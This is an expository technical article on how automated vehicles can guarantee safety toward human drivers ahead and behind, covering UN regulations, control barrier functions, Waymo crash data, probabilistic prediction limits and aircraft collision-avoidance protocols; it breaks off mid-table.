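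In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules that compare the system's conduct with that of a competent human driver, instead of listing what its neighbours might do. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft also required the system to be free of unreasonable safety risk. The comparison still involves assumptions about neighbours, because a competent driver is prepared for some of their mistakes but not every possible one. However, competent drivers do not calculate $b_l$, and they often follow more closely than a worst-case proof would allow.

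The forum adopted two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, records it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can build into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what this second version requires of manufacturers: a safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; a documented argument that the vehicle is safe; and monitoring after it goes on sale. *ADS* also records China's statement that its national version would be based on the global text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

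A guarantee like RSS belongs naturally in the manufacturer's safety argument, along with the evidence for its assumptions. Without numerical requirements, two manufacturers could defend different following distances. A guidance document is meant to make such judgements more consistent. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September. The responsible UN group was still discussing it in October and began planning a second phase of work that month, according to the group's agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

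## What can an agent promise about the actor behind?

An agent can widen the gap ahead by slowing down, but this shortens the gap behind. Let $s_f$ be the gap behind and $v_f$ the follower's speed. The gap ahead changes at the rate $v_l - v$, as before, and the gap behind at the rate $v - v_f$. Their sum changes at the rate $v_l - v_f$, which does not depend on the agent's own speed. An agent with 40 metres ahead and 20 behind can speed up briefly to make both gaps 30 metres, but the total stays at 60 metres until one of its neighbours changes speed.

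A car waiting at a red light cannot avoid being hit from behind by a driver who never looks up. An agent therefore cannot give a worst-case guarantee about the follower without assuming a good deal about how that follower drives. It can still promise to leave a reasonably careful follower enough time and room to stop, but to do so it must keep extra room ahead of itself.

### Braking no harder than the follower can

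Xi Liu, Ke Ma and P. R. Kumar calculated this price in *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles*. In their model, automated cars can brake harder than human-driven ones. An automated car that used its full braking power could stop in a distance that the human behind it cannot match. The paper therefore limits an automated car with a human behind it to the human's braking rate, $b_h$. The car ahead may still brake at the automated rate, $b_a$, so the agent needs a gap of at least

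$$\frac{v^2}{2b_h} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_a},$$

plus a standstill gap and small terms for the interval at which the controller takes its measurements. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with $b_h$ = 6 m/s² and $b_a$ = 8 m/s², this is 75 − 56.25, or about 19 metres. With another automated car behind it, the agent could brake at 8 m/s² and the two terms would cancel.

The safe-distance formula for the car ahead has the same hidden drawback. In the earlier example, an agent that promised to brake at 6 m/s² needed a 39-metre gap. At 8 m/s², it would need only 19 metres, and a lane of such cars could carry about 4,500 vehicles an hour rather than 2,450. A longer gap allows gentler braking. With a half-second response and the 60-metre gap of the two-second rule, the agent can stop behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² without braking harder than 4.4 m/s² itself.

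The theorem also requires human drivers always to stay far enough back to stop behind the car ahead if both brake at 6 m/s². They need not know whether that car is automated, and they may ignore everyone behind them. This is close to what driving schools teach, but the formula includes no reaction time beyond the controller's measuring interval, so drivers with slower reactions must leave extra room. At 30 m/s, a driver who reacts after one second has to keep about 30 metres back.

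A human driver who keeps 30 metres behind the agent just manages to stop if the agent brakes at 6 m/s², but runs into it at a relative speed of about 47 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver breaks the rule and follows at 15 metres, half a second behind, they hit the agent at about 22 km/h even when it brakes at only 6 m/s². The theorem then no longer covers the lane as a whole, although the agent still has enough room to avoid hitting the car ahead.

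One human driver can limit the braking of many automated cars. Liu, Ma and Kumar let automated cars form platoons, which are closely spaced groups that move together. A platoon with a human driver behind it may brake only at the human's rate.

Lane changes require more space. A human ahead may leave the lane at any moment, so on a multi-lane road an automated car has to stay a full stopping distance behind, calculated at the human's braking rate. At 30 m/s that is 75 metres, which limits a lane of cars spaced this way to about 1,350 vehicles an hour. To change lanes, the automated car must be far enough ahead of every human behind it to finish the manoeuvre before any of them comes within stopping distance. If the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds and the speed limit is 30 m/s, the car needs about 195 metres of road with no human driver on it, so in busy traffic it would hardly ever change lanes.

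Liu, Ma and Kumar warn that, because of these distances, provably safe traffic may carry fewer cars. Human drivers, they write, "dangerously trade off safety for throughput" by following too closely. Platoons can recover the lost capacity because their cars need almost no gap between them. In a single-lane simulation that started at 5 m/s, with 2.5 metres between the cars of a platoon, mixed traffic carried more vehicles than purely human traffic only when a fairly large share of the cars were automated.

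### A barrier for the gap behind

A fixed limit on braking applies even when the human has plenty of room. Control barrier functions allow the limit to depend on the situation. A control barrier function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and it turns the safe set into a condition on what the controller may do at each instant. Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024), in *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, use the agent's spare gap $Q = s - cv$, where $c$ is a minimum headway, and require

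$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \ge -\gamma Q$$

for some positive constant $\gamma$. The spare gap may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, so it never becomes negative. Since $dQ/dt = v_l - v - ca$, the condition sets an upper limit on the agent's acceleration:

$$a \le \frac{v_l - v + \gamma Q}{c}.$$

With the simulation's values ($c$ = 0.8 s and $\gamma$ = 5 per second), an agent at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s must stop accelerating when the gap falls to 17 metres. At 16 metres, where the spare gap is zero, it must brake at 6.25 m/s² or more. The safety filter described earlier for a car behind a human driver works this way.

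The gap behind is harder to protect. The follower's spare gap, $Q_f = s_f - c_f v_f$, changes at the rate $v - v_f - c_f a_f$, where $a_f$ is the human's acceleration. The agent's own acceleration is not in this rate, so it can affect the gap only by first changing the agent's speed, $v$.

Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, found a way round this by comparing the two spare gaps. In the later version by Zhao and colleagues, the agent must keep $Q_f - \eta Q$ from becoming negative, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the human must always have at least half as much spare room as the agent. The agent's acceleration does affect $Q$, so the barrier condition now gives a lower limit:

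$$a \ge \frac{v_l - v + \gamma Q}{c} + \frac{c_f a_f - (v - v_f) - \gamma Q_f}{\eta c}.$$

When the follower runs short of room, the agent has to give up some of its own by speeding up, or by braking less.

Zhao and colleagues simulated a human driver who suddenly accelerated at 5 m/s² towards the automated car ahead. A controller designed only to smooth traffic let the human's spare gap become negative. With the barrier condition added, the automated car accelerated harder and the human's spare gap stayed positive.

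### What the agent must know about its follower

The lower limit depends on the follower's gap, speed and acceleration. The agent can measure or receive the gap and speed, but it has to predict the acceleration from a model of how people drive. Zhao and colleagues fitted their model to recorded motorway traffic. When they simulated a human who drove differently from the model, the protection failed.

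They restored it by assuming that the human's real acceleration could differ from the model by up to 5 m/s². With the simulation's settings, this allowance raises the lower limit by 12.5 m/s². In steady traffic at 20 m/s, the original limit would permit braking at almost 19 m/s², more than any ordinary car can manage. The robust version permits about 6 m/s². An agent that knows little about its follower therefore has roughly the same braking limit as in Liu, Ma and Kumar's theorem.

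In these designs, human-driven cars broadcast their position and speed by radio. If a car is not connected, Zhao and colleagues drop the condition that protects its driver. A rear-facing radar could measure the gap and speed of the car directly behind, but not of the cars hidden behind it. Zhao and Yu (2023) report in *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances* that the agent can estimate the state of the whole line from its own gap and speed and the speed of the last follower, provided it has a good linear model of the drivers in between. They also warn that delays in the radio link or the brakes can break the guarantee. To compensate, they predict the state past the delay and add a margin for the error, which requires a known limit on how hard the car ahead can accelerate or brake.

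In the simulations, an automated car that received data from human-driven cars further ahead drove more smoothly, but its smallest spare gap shrank. Data from the cars behind made little difference to smoothness, though the agent needs it to protect individual followers.

Two connected automated cars can help protect the unconnected drivers between them. Zhao and colleagues added a condition that stops the two cars from squeezing the whole group into too short a stretch of road. They proved that, if brakes and engines have no limits, this condition never conflicts with the requirement that each automated car keep a safe distance from the car ahead. In one simulation, the rear car began to slow earlier, and its hardest braking fell from 5 to 4 m/s². However, the condition controls only the group's total length, so two of the human drivers in between can still collide.

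### When the front and the rear conflict

The upper limit on acceleration protects the agent, and the lower limit protects the human behind. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no acceleration satisfies both. Comparing the two formulas shows when this happens. With the same $\gamma$ in each, as in the simulation, the limits conflict exactly when

$$\frac{dQ_f}{dt} < -\gamma Q_f,$$

that is, when the human's spare gap is already shrinking faster than a barrier condition would allow. The method can thus guarantee the follower's safety only as long as the follower's own gap is behaving acceptably. The agent can help by acting early, but once the human is closing in too fast, it can only reduce the danger.

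Both papers resolve the conflict by prioritising the gap ahead. The upper limit is a hard constraint that the controller may never violate, while the lower limit is a soft one that it may violate at a heavy penalty in the calculation that selects the acceleration. Yu and colleagues give four reasons. The controller is responsible first for its own car, and a crash with the car ahead would also involve the cars behind. Human drivers may not behave as the model predicts. The follower's protection also depends mathematically on the agent's, since a positive $Q_f - \eta Q$ is not a useful guarantee once $Q$ is negative.

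The third reason is the most convincing, because an agent would be reckless to drive towards a car it can see in order to escape a crash that a doubtful model predicts. In their simulations, when the rear driver of two humans following the agent suddenly sped up, a smoothing controller that responded to the followers also accelerated and could hit the car ahead. The safety filter prevented this.

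But the ranking can make the people behind less safe. In the same scenario, Yu and colleagues varied the minimum time margin in the filter. Longer margins generally kept the agent safe against larger disturbances, but the longest one reduced the range of disturbances that the last human survived. Limited brakes weaken even the hard constraint. When they capped braking at 7 m/s², the agent hit a leader that had braked at 6 m/s² almost to a standstill, unless the time margin was long enough.

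When an agent changes lanes, it may have to rely on the driver now behind it to brake. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2026) considers a car that must swerve into the next lane because someone has suddenly appeared in front of it. The agent may have no room if it assumes that the driver in that lane will hold a steady speed, but a gap opens if it assumes that the driver will see it coming and slow down.

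Quan and colleagues include the reaction of the driver behind in the barrier condition. They allow for a bounded error in the driver's predicted acceleration and for several times at which the driver might start to respond. In simulation, the agent could change lanes where a simpler barrier function ruled it out. This is useful in an emergency, but the agent now relies on the driver's cooperation. If the driver reacts later than any of the modelled times, the condition no longer guarantees that the cars will not collide.

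### How often other drivers hit driverless cars from behind

Crash reports have shown the front-rear asymmetry from the beginning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Californian test reports from September 2014 to March 2017. In most of the reported crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the automated car, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped.

The same pattern appears at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed seven months of Waymo's crash reports, from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. In 48 of the 78 serious crashes (62%), another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

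| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that a speeding car hit | 1 |

Such a large share does not establish that driverless cars brake in ways that surprise people, because the share also rises when a fleet causes fewer crashes of its own. Checking this requires comparing crashes per mile.

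The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made that comparison in *Rise of the machines*. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, counting crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

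These two rates are enough to produce a lopsided share. Every ordinary rear-end collision has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers are in each position about equally often. If human drivers had 100 of each over some distance, driverless cars would have 9 as the striking vehicle and 60 as the struck one. They would be the struck vehicle in 87% of their rear-end collisions, even though they had far fewer collisions overall. The results do not support the idea that driverless cars attract more rear-end crashes than human drivers do. They also fit the theory, since the improvement is much larger for the gap that the agent controls.

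The 40% figure is less certain than it looks. According to Collision Repair Mag, the study found only 64 reportable Waymo crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, only some of which were rear-end collisions. The results apply to one company's cars, and a lower rate may partly reflect where and when they drove. IIHS also said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

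None of these counts can show whether the agent provoked the driver behind. To tell, an investigator would need the agent's braking rate, the follower's speed and distance, and some idea of how a human would have braked in the same place. The published accounts come from the company and can leave all of this out. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* records a July 2026 crash in Las Vegas. A Waymo was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit its rear corner and then a utility pole, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. Waymo's account omits how sharply its car was slowing.

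The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 collision in Atlanta in which a car moved into the lane of a Waymo already standing at a red light and hit it from behind. The Waymo's braking can hardly have provoked that driver. Braking is a more plausible factor in the 19 serious crashes where the Waymo was moving or yielding, and perhaps in some where it had only just stopped. Legal fault would not show whether braking contributed, because the law usually blames the driver behind, even when gentler braking by the car in front would have prevented the crash. And if an agent's braking causes two human drivers further back to collide, the crash may never appear in the agent's record.

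## Can data on human behaviour replace worst-case assumptions?

A worst-case guarantee has to cover behaviour that hardly ever happens. Most drivers brake gently nearly all the time, but an agent that keeps the safe distance always leaves enough room to stop if the car ahead makes an emergency stop. If the agent knew how often people brake hard, it could keep a shorter gap and accept a small, stated chance of failure. Recorded data would then replace the assumed maximum braking, and the guarantee would become probabilistic.

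The usual method is to train a model on recorded driving to predict a neighbour's path over the next few seconds. Engineers then draw a region around the prediction that should contain the real path in all but a fraction $p$ of cases, and the agent plans a path that stays outside it. If the region does miss only a fraction $p$ of paths, the chance of a collision during the planning period is at most $p$.

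Suppose the model predicts where the car ahead will be in two seconds, and its errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A region that extends 2 metres either side of the prediction misses the car in about one case in 20, and one that extends 5.7 metres misses it in one in 100 million. The large calculated reduction in risk from adding only 3.7 metres depends on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where engineers have almost no data.

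### Why the stated confidence fails for rare events

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) report that almost all the work they reviewed used failure probabilities of 0.001 or more. An agent that fails with that probability in every 10-second period will fail about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate from American crash statistics that the figure for human drivers is below $10^{-7}$, and argue that machines need about $10^{-8}$.

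Researchers tested the common prediction models on highD, a collection of vehicle paths filmed by drones over German motorways. They cut the paths into 10-second pieces and used the first two seconds of each to find similar pieces, in which the car had stayed within two feet of the same path in similar traffic. Each model then had to predict the rest of the piece. The test favoured the models because every test case had close matches in the training data, the models were given the lane the driver was heading for, and a prediction had to hold for only two seconds, since a real planner would soon replace it.

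Even so, the Gaussian model was roughly right only for failure probabilities of 0.01 and above. Combining up to four Gaussians did not help at small probabilities. A popular model that treats drivers as nearly optimal decision-makers reduces to a Gaussian in this test, so it fails in the same way. The regions were also impractically large. At a failure probability of about $10^{-7}$, the region around a car spread into the neighbouring lanes because drivers occasionally swerve, so other cars would have had difficulty driving alongside.

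More data cannot correct a fitted probability curve that has the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues showed this with artificial data from a Gaussian with uneven noise added. When the model predicted that a small fraction of points would fall outside the fitted region, about ten times as many did, however many training points they used.

Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape, but finds the smallest tube that contains the required share of recorded paths. It needs enough recordings to include paths outside the tube. Seeing a one-in-a-million event takes about a million recordings, and estimating its frequency takes many more. In the highD tests, the smallest probability the method could handle halved each time the amount of data doubled. If that trend continued, reaching $10^{-8}$ would take trillions of kilometres of driving, compared with the roughly 5 trillion kilometres that all cars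 and lorries in the United States covered in 2018.

A better algorithm would not avoid this cost. Any method that sorts paths into those inside a region and those outside it is a classifier, and a theorem of learning theory sets a minimum for the number of examples $N$ that a classifier needs:

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{p} + \frac{V}{p}\right).$$

Here $V$ measures how flexible the model is and $C$ is a constant. Reducing $p$ by a factor of ten therefore requires at least ten times as much data.

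Redundancy works for independent sensors but does not help much with predicting human behaviour. Two models that predict the same driver are not independent, since both will probably be wrong when the driver does something very unusual.

### How often drivers surprise the model

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a curve that fits both rare and common deviations. They used drone recordings of human drivers in the United States and China, the highD dataset, and data from automated cars and cars under adaptive cruise control. From 2.4 seconds of driving data, a neural network predicted the car's acceleration 0.2 seconds later and the standard deviation of its error. They then divided the actual error by that standard deviation to get a number $n$ that researchers can compare across cars and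 roads.

The chance $p$ that the error exceeds $n$ standard deviations in either direction followed what the paper calls a shifted power law:

$$n = a\,(p^k - 1), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p = \left(1 + \frac{n}{a}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The constant $a$ sets the scale (it is not an acceleration here). The constant $k$ is negative and determines how slowly large errors become rarer.

On average, errors beyond five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a Gaussian predicts. The ratio ranged from about 5,300 to more than 500,000 across datasets. For the shifted power law, the average ratio was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two other heavy-tailed distributions, the Laplace and Student's t, underestimated the frequency of these errors by average factors of roughly 4 to 27.

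At the first highD location, the fitted values for speeding up and braking were $a = 2.21$ and $k = -0.223$. The chance of an error beyond five standard deviations is then

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{5}{2.21}\right)^{-1/0.223} \approx 0.005.$$

With five predictions a second, each car should produce an error of five standard deviations about every 40 seconds. If the errors were Gaussian, one would occur about every four days of continuous driving. Most of these errors are harmless. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², the error is only 0.5 m/s², which is a light touch on the brakes.

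Covering all but one case in 100 million requires

$$n = 2.21\,\big(10^{8 \times 0.223} - 1\big) \approx 130$$

standard deviations, compared with 5.7 for a Gaussian. This figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data, and it is very sensitive to the fit. The same calculation for the other five highD locations gives between about 160 and 20,000 standard deviations. The study is strong evidence that the Gaussian is wrong, but it does not establish how common the rarest manoeuvres are.

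Chen and colleagues also simulated traffic with each curve. Simulated human drivers with Gaussian errors had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although real drivers would have had about 70. With the shifted power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 for real drivers. The agreement is encouraging but loose. The published test statistic implies that the second simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and produced about four crashes. The simulation's equations also don't limit the accelerations it draws, so a simulated car can brake harder than any tyre would allow.

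Automated cars were no easier to predict than human drivers. When the researchers fixed $a$ at 5 for every dataset, the average size of $k$ was 0.209 for automated cars and 0.210 for human drivers. An agent therefore cannot assume a thinner tail just because the car ahead is automated.

### When tyres set the margin

With a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², 130 standard deviations is 13 m/s². Few cars can brake harder than about 10 m/s². The region therefore contains every acceleration the car ahead can produce, and the recorded data no longer affect its size. The agent has to leave room for the hardest braking tyres and road allow, which is the worst-case assumption the data were supposed to replace.

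In this example, the data stop helping once the allowed failure probability falls to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per prediction, but they are useful for weaker guarantees. At one failure in 1,000 predictions, the region extends only 0.8 m/s² either side of the prediction, so an agent can plan a smooth and efficient drive around what people usually do. It still needs a worst-case fallback for behaviour outside that region.

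These probabilities also apply to a single step of 0.2 seconds, and an emergency stop lasts many steps. An engineer cannot multiply them as if the steps were independent, because a driver who has started to brake hard will usually continue.

Cheng and colleagues recommend combining learned predictions with assume-guarantee contracts. A learned model would predict what drivers normally do, while the contract would rule out certain behaviour altogether, such as pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it. This combination is sensible, but the contract is still a worst-case assumption, and a legacy actor has not agreed to it. Data can show how often drivers break such a rule, which helps regulators decide whether the assumption is reasonable.

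### Coverage without a curve

Conformal prediction avoids the problem of choosing a curve. Engineers set aside $N$ recorded encounters that they did not use to train the predictor. For each, they calculate a score, such as the largest distance between the predicted path and the real one. They sort the scores and take as their margin the one at position

$$m = \lceil (N+1)(1-p) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 encounters and $p = 0.1$, the margin is the 900th smallest score. The agent then keeps at least this distance, plus its normal clearance, from the predicted path.

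If the new encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This result holds even if the predictor is poor, because a poor predictor produces large scores and therefore a large margin.

The condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the new encounter in among the recorded ones would not change the probabilities. A pedestrian recorded in front of a slow car is not exchangeable with one facing a car that accelerates.

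The coverage is an average over everything in the data. Suppose four-fifths of the encounters are on open roads and one-fifth are at junctions. A region that contains every path on open roads but only half of those at junctions has the promised 90% coverage. A passenger who mostly crosses junctions would be much less safe than 90% coverage implies.

Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data for rare failures. With too few recordings, $m$ is larger than $N$, no recorded score is large enough, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives the margin as infinite. A failure probability of $10^{-8}$ requires almost 100 million recorded encounters, or about 278,000 hours at 10 seconds each, and the margin would then be the largest recorded error. This is far less data than trillions of kilometres, partly because the method guarantees only average coverage.

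### When the agent changes what it measured

A region calibrated with one controller may be wrong for the next, because people react to how the agent drives. Using the region also changes the controller. Once the agent starts keeping a calibrated distance from others, they move differently than they did in the calibration data.

Binny and Dixit studied this in simulations of small vehicles that cross a circle and avoid each other. Without any region, vehicles collided in 43% of runs with two vehicles and 35% with three. Binny and Dixit compared a region calibrated once, from 1,000 runs, with one recalibrated four times, from 250 runs each. In a further version, they also retrained the predictor each time. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

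| Method | Two vehicles: outside region (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: outside region (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The region calibrated once was far too large with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and much too small with three. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a region based on old data will be large enough to be safe.

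Recalibration works if the process settles. Binny and Dixit proved that it does when a change in the margin causes a smaller change in behaviour, which in turn causes a still smaller change in the next margin. But in their simulations with three vehicles and no retraining, the regions began to change again after the fourth round. Even if the process settles, the guarantee covers only the final controller, not the earlier rounds.

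Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, extended the guarantee to every round. Their method assumes a limit on how much other people's paths can change when the agent's plan changes. If the last round's data give a margin $q$, the next plan must use a margin $R'$ that satisfies

$$R' \ge q + \kappa\,|R' - R|,$$

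where $R$ is the present margin. The constant $\kappa$ combines how strongly the plan responds to a change in margin with how strongly people respond to a change in plan.

Suppose a self-driving car has kept a margin of 2 metres from a pedestrian's predicted path, but the data show that 1 metre would have been enough. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the next margin can shrink only to 1.33 metres. The extra 0.33 metres covers what the pedestrian might do differently when the car comes closer. After another round of measurements, the margin can shrink again.

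Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pedestrian who moves away from a car, using a predictor that deliberately ignored this reaction. Their regions kept the guaranteed 90% coverage in every round while the margin shrank. When they recalibrated without the extra allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and later recovered. When they calibrated the region only once, coverage fell almost to zero and stayed there. A path outside the region does not necessarily lead to a collision. In a second test with six drones, every method avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep clear.

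The repair depends on the limit on people's reactions, which is a worst-case assumption about the neighbours because the guarantee requires it to hold for every pedestrian and every plan. The limit excludes a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb whose decision to step out depends on a tiny change in the car's speed. The researchers can estimate the limit from data, but the theorem does not cover an estimate that is too low. The method also needs an initial margin already known to be safe. The experiments allowed failure in 10% of cases, ten million times the target of $10^{-8}$.

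Neighbours can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to this problem and lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that may differ from the training data. An engineer still has to decide how large a change to allow for.

### How many miles would prove a low death rate

A manufacturer could avoid modelling people altogether and simply count crashes. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a true rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that it completes $M$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda M}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the fleet must drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

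$$M = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is safer than they are, and about 300 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer.

A manufacturer can demonstrate safety fastest if its self-driving fleet has no fatal crashes. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers will still have some, and showing that its lower rate is not luck would take about 7 billion miles and at least 56 deaths. Less severe crashes are much more common, so a fleet can build up convincing evidence about them far sooner.

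### The driverless record so far

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% not reported to the police. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its vehicles hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

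The table gives the crash totals implied by the published rates. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
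| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but the improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent, which is consistent with an agent being able to do little about the driver behind it.

These figures come from a company reporting on its own cars, but it publishes the underlying data, and an independent comparison by IIHS supports the general result. That comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles, and found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, based on a small sample. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis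 show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS also warned that inconsistent American reporting rules make accurate comparisons difficult.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes it the right comparison for judging what happens when driverless cars replace ordinary driving, but it does not show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive driver. The company says it cannot properly compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. It also has no results for snow, since none of its current cities gets much.

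The record provides less evidence about deaths. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 7% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance, so even a record without a single death would fall just short of the 95% standard.

### After a software update

The record from the 271 million miles is an average over successive software releases, so it does not establish that the next release is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose restarting the count after each change to the planning software. This is correct for a purely statistical proof, but it would discard useful evidence if the update only changed how the car handles one type of roadworks.

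Before each release, Waymo judges the new software against its own safety criteria and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that this approval process works. A long run of good releases is fair evidence that it does, and so a reason to expect the next release to be good too. But this evidence is weakest when an update is unlike the earlier ones, for example when the company replaces the whole planner.

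The rarer the harm, the more miles a new release needs to confirm the expectation. Over 10 million miles, a release that matches the fleet's record would have about 7 injury crashes, while one no better than human drivers would have about 38, so a serious decline would soon be visible. To show that it is better than the human average on serious injuries, the release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. For deaths, it would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Passengers and other road users bear the risk while the release drives these miles.

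Replaying old recordings can find many faults before release, but the people in them reacted to the old software, so an update breaks exchangeability between the recordings and future driving. To apply the old statistics to new software, a manufacturer has to argue either that the car will behave the same in the situations that matter, or that its neighbours' responses will change only by a limited amount.

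## Does a shared protocol help when some neighbours do not follow it?

An agent can assume more about a neighbour that has agreed in advance how to behave. Human drivers have no such agreement with automated cars, but large aircraft have shared a collision avoidance protocol since the 1990s. Their systems track nearby aircraft and advise the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is less than a minute away. Other aircraft in the same airspace carry older equipment or none, and pilots do not always follow the advice.

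### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. The long-established system, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their identity and usually their altitude. It estimates the time left before a possible collision by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed.

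If that time is short, TCAS II first issues a traffic advisory, which only prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory, which gives instructions for climbing, descending or levelling off, typically follows 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

To choose the advisory, TCAS II assumes that the other aircraft will hold its present speed and direction, and that its own pilot will respond after five seconds. It compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance.

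If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first to choose a direction sends the other a message such as "do not pass above", and the other must choose the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its advisory. This is an assume-guarantee contract that both sides have accepted, since each aircraft relies on exactly what the other has announced.

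A head-on encounter at the same altitude shows what the contract adds. Suppose a pilot responds to a climb advisory as EUROCONTROL expects, starting after five seconds and accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity (8 ft/s²) until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute (25 ft/s). From about eight seconds after the advisory, the height gained in feet is

$$y(t) = 25\,(t-5) - \frac{25^2}{2\times 8} \approx 25t - 164.$$

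A near midair collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| What the other aircraft does | Time until they are 100 feet apart vertically | Vertical distance after 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Descends in the same way | 8.6 s | 920 ft |
| Stays level | 10.6 s | 460 ft |
| Climbs in the same way | Never | 0 ft |

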